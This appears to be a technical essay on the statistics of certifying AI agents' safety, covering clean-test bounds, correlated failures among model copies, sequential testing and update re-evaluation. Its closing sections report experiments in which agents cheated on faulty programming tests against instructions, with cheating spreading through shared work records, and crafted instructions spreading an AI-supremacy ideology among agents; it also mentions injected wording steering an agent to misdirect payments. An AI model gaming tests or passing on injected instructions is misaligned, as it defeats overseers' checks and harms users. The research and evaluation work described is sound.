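An agent with a very small V seldom fails in deployment, and an agent with a large V seldom passes the test, so the worst value of V lies in between. Writing u for (1 − V)^M turns the expression into u^(N/M) × (1 − u). Setting its derivative to zero gives u = N/(N + M), so the worst case is

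(N/(N + M))^(N/M) × M/(N + M).

This upper limit holds whatever the agent's V. The table shows the limit for a test of 10,000 episodes, next to the chance of a clean deployment under Littlewood and Strigini's prior.

| Deployment episodes M | Most dangerous V | Chance that this agent passes and then fails | Chance of a clean deployment after a clean test, N/(N + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000095 | 3.5% | 91% |
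| 10,000 | 0.000069 | 25% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.000024 | 72% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000046 | 95% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00000069 | 99% | 0.1% |

The bottom row shows the refund agent's first day. An agent that averages seven mishandled requests a day passes the test more than 99% of the time, but it will almost certainly mishandle at least one request that day.

To keep the worst case below 5%, the evaluator needs N to be about seven times M. This is lower than the earlier ratio of 58 because the 5% is a share of all tests, including those the agent fails. With N = 7M, the most dangerous agent passes only 39% of the time, but when it passes, it has a one in eight chance of a violation in deployment. A company that has just seen a clean test would care about the one in eight. With N = 58.4M, an agent with more than a 5% chance of a violation in deployment would pass the test less than 5%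 of the time.

### The same problem in aircraft software

The same arithmetic applies to civil aircraft, which are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their figure corresponds to about 100 million flying hours, or roughly nine hours a day for each aircraft, so MV, the expected number of failures, is 0.1. The computer is also only one of many critical systems on board.

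Butler and Finelli made a similar argument at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applying the same formula to program inputs instead of episodes. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, the probability of failure on each input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure is then about ten billion hours, so testing until the first failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

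Much of that difficulty came from expensive hardware and inputs that arrived in real time. Butler and Finelli thought engineers could seldom afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. They calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A company testing a language model can run thousands of copies at once, so its budget is more likely than time to limit how much it can test.

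*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks that required them to call software interfaces. The average cost per run ranged from 0.4 to 17 cents, depending on the model. At those prices, 30 million runs would cost $120,000 to $5.1 million, and 584 million would cost $2.3 million to $99 million. A large company could pay for that, provided a program can judge the results.

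Littlewood and Strigini also noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, that faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. They argue that as tests get longer, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. A judging program that misses one violation in three would undermine a clean record of 584 million episodes as easily as a clean record of 10,000.

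Littlewood and Strigini also objected that many writers had cited them as saying that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below some fixed number, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. They replied that they had set no such limit and that it would be absurd to apply one to every system. They had shown how much failure-free operation each claim needs at each level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much was practical. The misreading may come partly from a passage in the 1993 paper about British nuclear guidance, which did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

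Developers can repair each fault as it appears, but the most frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, developers made such repairs through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. The owner of a single machine would probably never see an error from a given fault of this kind, but a company with 5,000 machines would see one about every year.

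### Steps within an episode

Risk also builds up inside an episode. Suppose the refund agent takes 40 steps to settle a request, and each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the money to the wrong person. Then V is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁴⁰, or about 0.00004, which comes to 400 wrong payments a day. If the company moved the agent to complicated cases that take 400 steps each, V would be about ten times as high, even though the agent was no worse at any single step.

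The usual illustration concerns success at a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a baseline and also gives a formula that holds without independence. The chance of getting through n steps without a failure is

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ),

where λₜ, the *hazard*, is the probability that the first failure comes at step t, given that there was none before. The simple power of 0.99 is correct only if the hazard is 1% at every step.

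In practice, the hazard may change as an episode continues. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models became less accurate per step as the number of steps grew, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each extra step, as it would under a constant hazard. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed, so testing only shorter tasks would have given no warning of the failure.

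Wan and colleagues compared actual pass rates with those predicted if steps fail independently. They tested models on chains of up to 20 subtasks and on each subtask alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so with independent failures it should have passed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding two groups of chains that contained many tasks no model could pass, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

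Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain's grade depended on the last subtask and on the earlier ones that later work needed, so an agent could skip or fail some subtasks and still pass. The rest is probably because failures cluster. A model that does well at the start of a chain tends to do well on the rest, and almost all the runs that failed only in delivering the final answer came from two of the simulated environments. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed, and describes a split between runs that go well and runs that go badly off course.

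Clustering also makes it hard to tell whether the hazard rises or falls. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant hazard per minute of the time a human would need, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that the hazard falls. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5%. By step 41, the agent has failed on nearly all the harder tasks, so the average hazard among surviving runs is about 1.2%, even though the hazard within each task stayed constant.

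Zhao proposes running every task more than once. If each task has its own constant hazard, two runs of a task will both succeed as often as one run of a similar task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs will both succeed more often than the long one does, because they avoid its riskier second half. In one set of results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the pairs of runs for five leading models fitted a rising hazard better than a constant or falling one. In a later set, which fitted best depended on how METR had obtained the time each task takes a human. The first result could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

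These experiments measure failure to complete a task, and safety violations may follow a different pattern. An agent can often correct a wrong calculation before it finishes, but it may not be able to recover money it has already sent.

If a single bad step is enough to cause a violation, V cannot exceed the sum of the steps' risks, whether or not the steps are independent. With 40 steps at one in a million each, V is at most 0.00004. If the steps always went wrong together, V would be only 0.000001. Assuming independence gives a value almost at the top of this range, so it is a cautious assumption here, provided the risk of each step is correct for its place in the episode.

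When a violation requires two failures, it is dangerous to assume that they are independent. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong recipient once in 1,000 requests, and a program that checks payments misses one wrong recipient in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong payment in a million, or ten a day at ten million requests a day. But the checker's miss rate may have been measured on ordinary errors, and the requests that cause the agent to make errors may also cause the checker to miss them. If the checker misses all of the agent's errors, there will be 10,000 wrong payments a day.

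Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs once a second, in which three separately written programs vote on each decision. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as about 10⁻². A test long enough to measure how often each program fails may be far too short to show how often they fail together. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) warn that assuming independence can lead to severe underestimates of the risk for AI agents that use several tools in turn. They calculate upper bounds on the risk that hold for any correlation.

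An evaluator who runs and judges whole episodes doesn't need to know how the steps depend on one another, because V already includes the effect of that dependence. But the test episodes need the same mix of lengths as the company's real requests, since an agent that is reliable over 40 steps may be unreliable over 400.

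## Does the confidence level weaken as tests and model versions multiply?

The refund agent handles about 3.65 billion requests a year, and each one adds to the expected number of violations, but the evaluator's 95% confidence in the limit of 0.0003 stays the same. β concerns only whether the test sample was unrepresentative, which is already settled when deployment begins. Whether V is at most 0.0003 is also settled by then, and the answer is the same for every later request from the same source.

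*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) defines confidence over the N sampled cases alone, without reference to M. Multiplying 0.95 by itself for each day of use would therefore be a mistake. It would put the company's confidence below 1% after 90 days, even though the company had made no new claim.

### Several claims at once

β does accumulate when a company makes several claims, because each has its own chance of being false. If an evaluator makes K claims with the same β, the probability that at least one is false is at most Kβ, whether or not the errors are related. For twenty claims at 95% confidence, Kβ is 100%, so the evaluator has no assurance that all twenty are true.

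The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which uses β/K for each of the K claims. A clean test then needs about ln(K/β)/ε episodes. With β = 0.05, raising K from 1 to 1,000 increases the logarithm from 3.0 to 9.9, so each test becomes about 3.3 times as long. The refund agent would need 33,000 clean episodes instead of 10,000. By comparison, dividing ε by 1,000 for a single claim would require ten million.

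If the 1,000 claims are about different products, each product needs its own 33,000 episodes. If they are about 1,000 behaviours of one agent, the same episodes can be used for all of them, because the bound Kβ holds even when claims share data. With one agent, the evaluator may not need the correction. If the agent gets through 10,000 episodes without breaking any of the 1,000 requirements, the evaluator can count a breach of any requirement as a violation and make a single claim, that the agent breaks one or more requirements in at most 0.03% of episodes. That limit also applies to each requirement individually. The evaluator needs the correction when the test finds some breaches and they want a separate limit for each requirement.

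Kβ is an upper bound, and a company with very good agents will be far below it, because a claim about an agent whose V is below ε can't be false, however many such claims the company makes. False claims are most likely for agents whose V is just above ε, and developers may produce many of those if they stop improving an agent as soon as it seems good enough.

### Choosing among versions

Suppose developers build 20 versions, all with V just above 0.0003, and the evaluator tests each on 10,000 new episodes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company would then release a version with a false certificate. Using β = 0.05/20 lowers the chance of this to 5% but doubles each test to 20,000 episodes, which adds 200,000 episodes in total.

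Developers can do less testing if they choose a version by any method and then test only that version on new episodes. The results that led to the choice can't also serve as the test. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the candidate that looks safe tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated. If ten versions all have V = 0.001 and each gets 1,000 test episodes, there is a 99% chance that at least one will show no violations, though it is no better than the others. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help to produce their own successors, likewise requires a successor to be evaluated independently of the scores used to select it.

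The new test takes only 10,000 episodes if the chosen version passes. If it fails and the developers submit their next choice, they are again making a series of attempts and have to divide β among them. Calafiore's repetitive method also repeats until a design passes, so Calafiore makes the check large enough that the probability of the whole procedure ending with a bad design is at most β, however many rounds it takes.

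Drawing new episodes for every version may be too expensive, but reusing the old ones lets developers fit later versions to them, even if they learn only the scores. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes how to defend against this in medical software by rounding the test results to a coarse grid and applying a Bonferroni correction for all the versions that the developers might have submitted. Rounding helps because developers who learn less can respond in fewer ways. If they learn only whether each version passed, ten rounds can lead to at most 1,023 different versions (one in the first round, two in the second, and so on up to 512). Correcting for all of them makes the test about 3.3 times as long. The defence works only if the developers never see the episodes. Feng and colleagues find the correction too strict when most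 changes are improvements or the versions behave alike, and their own procedures use the correlation between versions to approve more of the good ones.

### Testing again after a failure

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) considered what should happen when a program fails its test and its developers repair it. The question arose over a nuclear reactor whose owner had offered to show that the protection software failed on at most one in 1,000 demands. Each demand simulated conditions in which the software had to shut the reactor down safely. Supporting the claim with 99% confidence requires 4,603 demands without a failure.

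The regulator would insist that any fault revealed by the test be removed. Under one proposal, the repaired program would then take the same test again, as if it were new. This seemed cautious because it gave no credit for successes before the failure, but Littlewood and Wright objected that it also ignores the failure. Even an unrepaired program would eventually pass if it kept taking the test. With V = 0.001, it has a 1% chance of passing each time, or about a 3% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

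Their alternative makes the total number of demands depend on the number of failures so far. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives totals of 4,603 demands with no failures, 6,636 with one, and 8,403 with two. If the program fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version has to complete another 5,636 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on demand 4,603, the repaired version needs only another 2,033.

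These totals reduce the problem of repeated attempts but do not remove it. If V is 0.001 and the repairs make no difference, the program has about a 2% chance of passing at one of the first three totals, twice the 1% that 99% confidence allows. Littlewood and Wright justify the rule in Bayesian terms, using a prior that treats every V between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives totals one demand lower. A Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the results, so it needs no correction for the number of attempts, but an evaluator who rejects the prior still has to make that correction.

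They prefer a stricter rule that sets a target for future performance instead of a limit on V. For example, the owner might have to show a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. This also takes about 4,600 clean demands at first, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two, so a repaired program always has to pass a longer test than the one it failed.

Both rules assume that V stays the same after a repair, but a bad repair could introduce a far worse fault. Littlewood and Wright concede that their model does not allow for this. An evaluator worried about bad repairs could require both the higher total and at least 4,603 clean demands since the last repair.

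### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also give a single version many chances to pass by recalculating the limit every few episodes and stopping as soon as it is low enough. A bound for fixed N has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at a single N chosen beforehand. With repeated checks, one lucky result is enough for the version to pass, so the chance of error can exceed 5%.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated model updates whose true rate of unwanted changes was exactly at the 2% limit. When they recalculated the Clopper–Pearson bound after every five samples, they falsely certified 33% of the updates instead of 5%. The simple clean test does not have this problem, even if the evaluator watches every episode, because the agent can pass at only one point, after N episodes without a violation.

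A *confidence sequence* lets the evaluator check the results as often as they like. It gives a limit for every sample size, and the probability that all the limits are correct is at least 1 − β. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary confidence intervals, which require the evaluator to fix the sample size or stopping time before seeing any data. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), confidence sequences let an evaluator stop asking a model benchmark questions once the estimate of its score is accurate enough.

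The mathematics resembles a bet. In the version Usama and Qadir use when ε is fixed in advance, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1, bets that V is below ε, and chooses a rate q lower than ε. Each clean episode multiplies the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and each violation multiplies it by q/ε. If V is ε or higher, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who waits until the stake reaches 20 before claiming that V is below ε therefore has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, however often they check.

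Usama and Qadir put half the stake on q = 0 and spread the rest over rates between 0 and ε. The half on q = 0 grows fastest but is lost at the first violation, and the test then continues with the rest. For the refund agent's limit of 0.0003, this test needs at most about 12,300 clean episodes, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary test, which is a modest increase for being able to continue after a violation.

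The limit is looser when ε is not fixed in advance. Usama and Qadir's confidence sequence covers every possible ε at once, and after N clean episodes it gives a limit of at most ln((N + 1)/β)/N. For 10,000 episodes this is about 0.0012, four times the limit from the rule of three. In their simulation, the confidence sequence falsely certified only 0.05% of the updates, compared with 3.3% for the test with ε fixed in advance, so it was much more conservative than necessary.

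Some confidence sequences are too loose for rare failures. The method in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) approves a model once its observed violation rate plus a margin is within the limit. The margin, √(ln(2 log₂(2N)/β)/(2N)), depends only on N and β, so it is still 1.8% after 10,000 episodes even if none had a violation. Continuous checking widens the intervals less for averages that are not close to zero. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives intervals less than twice as wide as those for a fixed sample.

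### When the model changes

New weights give a new V, and a change to the agent's memory, tools or workflow may do the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore recommends evaluating the complete configuration that the company will deploy. Outsiders may not know whether a company has done this. *Silent Updates* (2026) assesses AI providers partly by whether they repeat and republish their safety evaluation when they update a model.

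The simplest solution is to test every version on new episodes. A company that doesn't know how many versions it will release can still keep the total error probability within β by allowing version t an error probability of 6β/(π²t²), as Usama and Qadir do. These probabilities add up to β over infinitely many versions. With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.0003, the first version needs about 11,600 clean episodes, the tenth 27,000 and the hundredth 42,000. The probability that the company ever issues a false certificate is then at most 5%.

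The company could save on testing by showing that an update changed very little. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that when two versions make the same decision on a request, they are either both right or both wrong. V can therefore rise by no more than the rate at which the versions disagree. The company can measure that rate by running both versions on the same requests, without judging the results. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without anyone labelling a case. The argument does not cover open-ended answers whose quality somebody has to judge.

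For rare violations, however, updated models' answers usually differ from the original models' far too often for this to help. Usama and Qadir trained models on narrow subjects and counted how many of their multiple-choice answers on other subjects changed. Medical training changed 9.9% of the non-medical answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 15.9% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on those questions moved by only about one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed almost none of this change. Even without an update, processing the same questions in different batches changed between 0.7% and 1% of answers, more than twenty times the refund agent's limit of 0.0003.

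If a company compares each version only with the previous one and accepts any update that raises V by at most 0.0001, thirty updates could take the agent from 0.0003 to 0.0033. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series may be slightly worse than the one before. It occurred often in simulations of simple approval rules. Testing every version against the same fixed limit prevents it.

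### Extending a limit to a new policy

In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) derive a limit for a new version before anyone has run it. They work with *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They start with a base policy that an evaluator has tested and require that the new policy never makes any action more than α times as probable as the base policy does.

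An episode of T steps has T actions. The probability of a particular course of events is the probability of its starting point, multiplied by the probabilities of each action and of each response from the surroundings. If the starting points and surroundings behave as before, only the action probabilities change, and each grows by a factor of at most α. No course of events can then become more than αᵀ times as probable. Adding up all the courses that contain a violation gives

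new limit = old limit × αᵀ.

This step is a proof, so it requires no additional β. If the base limit holds, so do the limits for all policies derived from it, however many there are.

Cloete and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. They ran the base policy for about 10,000 episodes and obtained a limit of 0.009 at β = 10⁻⁷. With no failures, the limit would have been about 0.0016, so the robot evidently failed in some episodes. They then looked for policies that reached the goal faster. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum length of an episode from 100 steps to 21.

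Even so, the limit rose quickly. At α = 1.12 it was about 0.1, although the robot's average journey had shortened only from 14.0 steps to 13.7. Near α = 1.25 the limit reached 1, which made it useless. Cloete and colleagues also tested each new policy directly on 1,000 episodes, which gave limits of about 0.025 over the same range. Much of that 0.025 is probably due to the small number of episodes, because at β = 10⁻⁷ even 1,000 episodes without a failure would give a limit of 0.016.

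They trained one group of policies under the constraint on α. The directly tested limit for these policies stayed near 0.025 even at α = 100, where journeys fell to about 12 steps. A policy trained separately to reach the goal without regard for the hazard took about 11.3 steps at α = 100, but it violated the requirement far more often. The formula gives the same useless limit for both because it does not depend on which actions have become more probable.

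The bound is so loose because it covers the case where every action on every dangerous course becomes α times as probable. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so a policy can make some actions more probable only by making others less probable. A policy that steers away from the hazard may raise the probabilities of many actions without making a violation more likely.

The exponent is an even greater obstacle for language models. If the refund agent takes 40 steps, α must stay below about 1.017 to keep the company's limit from more than doubling. If each step is one word in a 1,000-word reply, α must stay below 1.0007, so no word's probability may rise by more than 0.07% of its old value. Almost any useful training would break that condition, whereas 10,000 new test episodes would give a limit without any condition on α.

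Prinster and colleagues also limit how much more probable the new policy can make an action, but they use data from the old policy to set that limit. They weight each old result according to how probable the new policy makes the action that led to it. They move from the safe policy towards the new one only while the estimated risk, with a cautious adjustment, stays within the user's tolerance. This avoids the worst-case multiplication by α at every step. The guarantee concerns the average risk over possible samples of old data, so it is weaker than a limit that holds with confidence 1 − β.

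An additive limit follows from an argument in *Dual-Frontier* (2026). If the two policies would choose differently with probability at most δ at each step, they differ somewhere in an episode of T steps with probability at most Tδ, so V rises by at most Tδ. This grows much more slowly with T than αᵀ does, but to guarantee an increase below 0.0003 over 40 steps, δ must be below 0.0000075. The paper also warns against reusing an old certificate when the new policy takes actions that never occurred in the old data. For example, if the company gives the refund agent a tool for issuing store credit, α is infinite for every use of it, and the 10,000 old episodes contain no evidence about how the agent will use it.

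## What changes when the episodes are run by copies of one model?

The refund agent that handles ten million requests a day is many copies of one model, with the same weights and usually the same instructions. If one copy mishandles a request, the others will probably mishandle it too, so their failures often won't be independent.

### One violation a day, or a million at once

Suppose a million copies each run one episode a day, and the average risk of a violation is one in a million per episode. If the copies fail independently, the company should expect an average of one violation a day. About 37% of days will have no violations, and the chance of ten or more in a day is about 10⁻⁷, which is roughly once every 25,000 years.

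Now suppose that all the copies fail together on one day in a million and never fail otherwise. The average is still one violation a day, but the company would have a 99.6% chance of seeing no violations in ten years. If the bad day did come, there would be a million of them.

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when many copies fail together because of one shared flaw, input or event. Most real cases lie between the two extremes. Every row of the table below averages one violation a day.

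| How the copies fail | Clean days | Chance of ten or more violations in a day | Violations each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 0.00001% | 1 |
| In groups of 10 | 90% | 9.5% | 10 |
| In groups of 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| All together | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

Correlation between episodes leaves the average number of violations unchanged. It can lower the chance that any violation occurs, but it makes very large numbers of violations more likely. A company that judged its safety by counting days without violations would therefore rate the bottom row best. A million violations once in 2,700 years and one violation a day have about the same average, so which is worse depends on what kind of risk is acceptable.

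Even a weak correlation between episodes matters at this scale. The correlation between two episodes, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or pass together. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second episode fails given that the first one does. If ρ = 0.001 and one copy fails, about a thousand of the other 999,999 can be expected to fail that day too.

The general formula is short. If each episode's result has variance s and every pair has correlation ρ, the number of violations in M episodes has variance

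Ms(1 + (M − 1)ρ).

For the million copies, Ms is about 1, so the standard deviation of the daily count is about 1 if the copies fail independently and about 32 if ρ is 0.001. Dividing the formula by M² gives the variance of the share of copies that fail. As M grows, this variance approaches ρs instead of zero, so some risk remains however many copies are added. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies language-model agents in financial markets, calls this remaining risk an "aggregation floor". It warns that a model could do very well on every standard evaluation and still have a high floor.

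### Why copies fail together

Copies may fail together because they share an unknown V, because one event triggers them all, or because they influence one another. Testing deals with these causes very differently.

Before the test, an evaluator might think there is one chance in 1,000 that the agent has a flaw that makes V = 0.001, and that otherwise V is zero. The average risk is then one in a million, but in deployment the million copies would produce either no violations ever or about a thousand every day. Ordinary testing is very good at distinguishing these two cases. The flawed agent has only a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 clean episodes, so a clean test reduces the average risk to less than one in ten billion.

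A shared trigger is harder to test for. A fraudster might post wording that persuades the agent to pay the wrong account, and thousands of people might use it the same afternoon. An update might introduce a fault into every copy at once, or the agent might miscalculate every refund deadline on 29 February. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at the same time.

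The trigger can also be something other than a technical fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that a single court ruling or the sudden withdrawal of a model they all rely on could raise the losses of many otherwise independent companies. It treats these shared shocks separately from the risks that arise when agents interact. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly separates common exposure from contagion.

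Contagion happens when copies read one another's messages, code or notes, and a failure in one makes failures in others more likely. It can raise the average number of violations as well as cluster them. If each violation directly causes R more on average, and R is below 1, then each original violation leads to an average total of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) violations, including itself. The total is twice the number of original violations at R = 0.5 and ten times that number at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, violations keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect or somebody intervenes. A test that runs each agent alone measures only the original violations.

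### How much a correlated test is worth

The same formula shows what correlation does to a test. Suppose the evaluator runs n episodes in groups of m, and any two episodes in a group have correlation ρ. The average result then has variance s(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. Independent episodes would give the same variance with a sample of only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This is the *effective sample size*. If an evaluator rewords each of 100 template requests 100 times, n is 10,000 and m is 100. With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 50.5 and the 10,000 episodes count as about 198 independent ones.

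| Correlation ρ within a template | Effective sample size | 95% limit after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

At ten million requests a day, the limit of 1.5% allows 150,000 mishandled requests instead of 3,000. Running each template 1,000 times instead of 100 would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 200, the number of templates divided by ρ.

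A simple case shows where the 1.5% comes from. Suppose some templates contain a trap that makes the agent fail half the time, and the rest are harmless. A template with a trap will almost certainly produce at least one failure in 100 runs, so a test with no failures amounts to checking 100 templates and finding no traps. By the rule of three, at most 3% of templates have traps. Those templates fail in half of their runs, so V is at most 1.5%.

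This case is close to the worst for a given ρ. If the templates' failure rates instead follow a smooth beta distribution with the same correlation, the 95% limit is about 0.6%, because many of the less dangerous templates would also have failed at least once in 100 runs. The effective sample size is therefore a cautious guide, provided the evaluator has the right ρ.

A clean test gives no estimate of ρ because it has no violations to compare. The evaluator has to take a value from elsewhere, and even a conservative Bayesian treatment of correlated tests requires some assumption about the dependence. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how closely repeated runs of the same task agree in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, whose tasks require reasoning and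 tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents.

So 0.5 is a realistic correlation for ordinary mistakes. Rare violations may behave differently. They are uncorrelated within templates if the agent gives a harmful answer to any request once in 10,000 tries, but highly correlated if one particular template triggers them. More capable models may also have higher correlations. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a higher correlation than the older GPT-4o at all three levels of difficulty, because it was more consistent about which questions it got right. This consistency means that repeating a question gives an evaluator less new information.

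An evaluator with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over as many different requests as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a typical mix of variation between and within tasks, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each.

A correlation too weak to matter in the test can still matter in deployment. With ρ = 0.001, the 10,000 templated episodes are about as informative as 9,100 independent ones. Among a million copies, the same correlation multiplies the variance of the daily count by about a thousand.

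### Why one day of testing misses daily triggers

All the episodes an evaluator runs on one day share that day's date, news, software and outside services, so they form a single group for any trigger that depends on the day. If the trigger makes every copy fail, ρ is 1, and the whole test counts as one observation however many episodes it contains.

The million copies described earlier all fail together on one day in a million. Supporting a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence normally takes about three million clean episodes, which the copies could complete in three days. But the evaluator would then have only three independent observations, one for each day. From three clean days, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of days are bad. Showing that at most one day in a million is bad would take about three million clean days, or more than 8,000 years.

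Spreading a test over time requires no extra episodes. An evaluator who runs 100 episodes on each of 100 days, instead of 10,000 on one day, has a more than 99% chance of detecting a trigger that occurs on one day in twenty. The evaluator can also simulate many days in an afternoon by setting the test system's clock to other dates, replaying old news and switching off outside services, but this only tests for triggers that somebody has thought to include.

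### Evidence that agents influence one another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Every agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

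Contagion explains only part of the cheating in teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it, so the sentence acted as a shared trigger. In a further experiment, Vaid changed only the record. Adding one accepted cheat to it raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

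To see how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others was 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest did so 2% of the time. Some of that gap may be because a problem that tempts one agent also tempts its neighbours, but the experiments with planted records show that seeing a cheat has a large effect by itself.

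Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. The results varied greatly by model and task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and always used programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

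Contagion was easier to prevent in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) than in Vaid's teams. The researchers used repeated rounds of selection to create instructions that would make agents adopt an idea and pass it on, then gave these instructions to one agent in a team of six. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash but not among copies of GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. A love of whales spread more widely. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission. In Vaid's teams, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating to 20% when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% still cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

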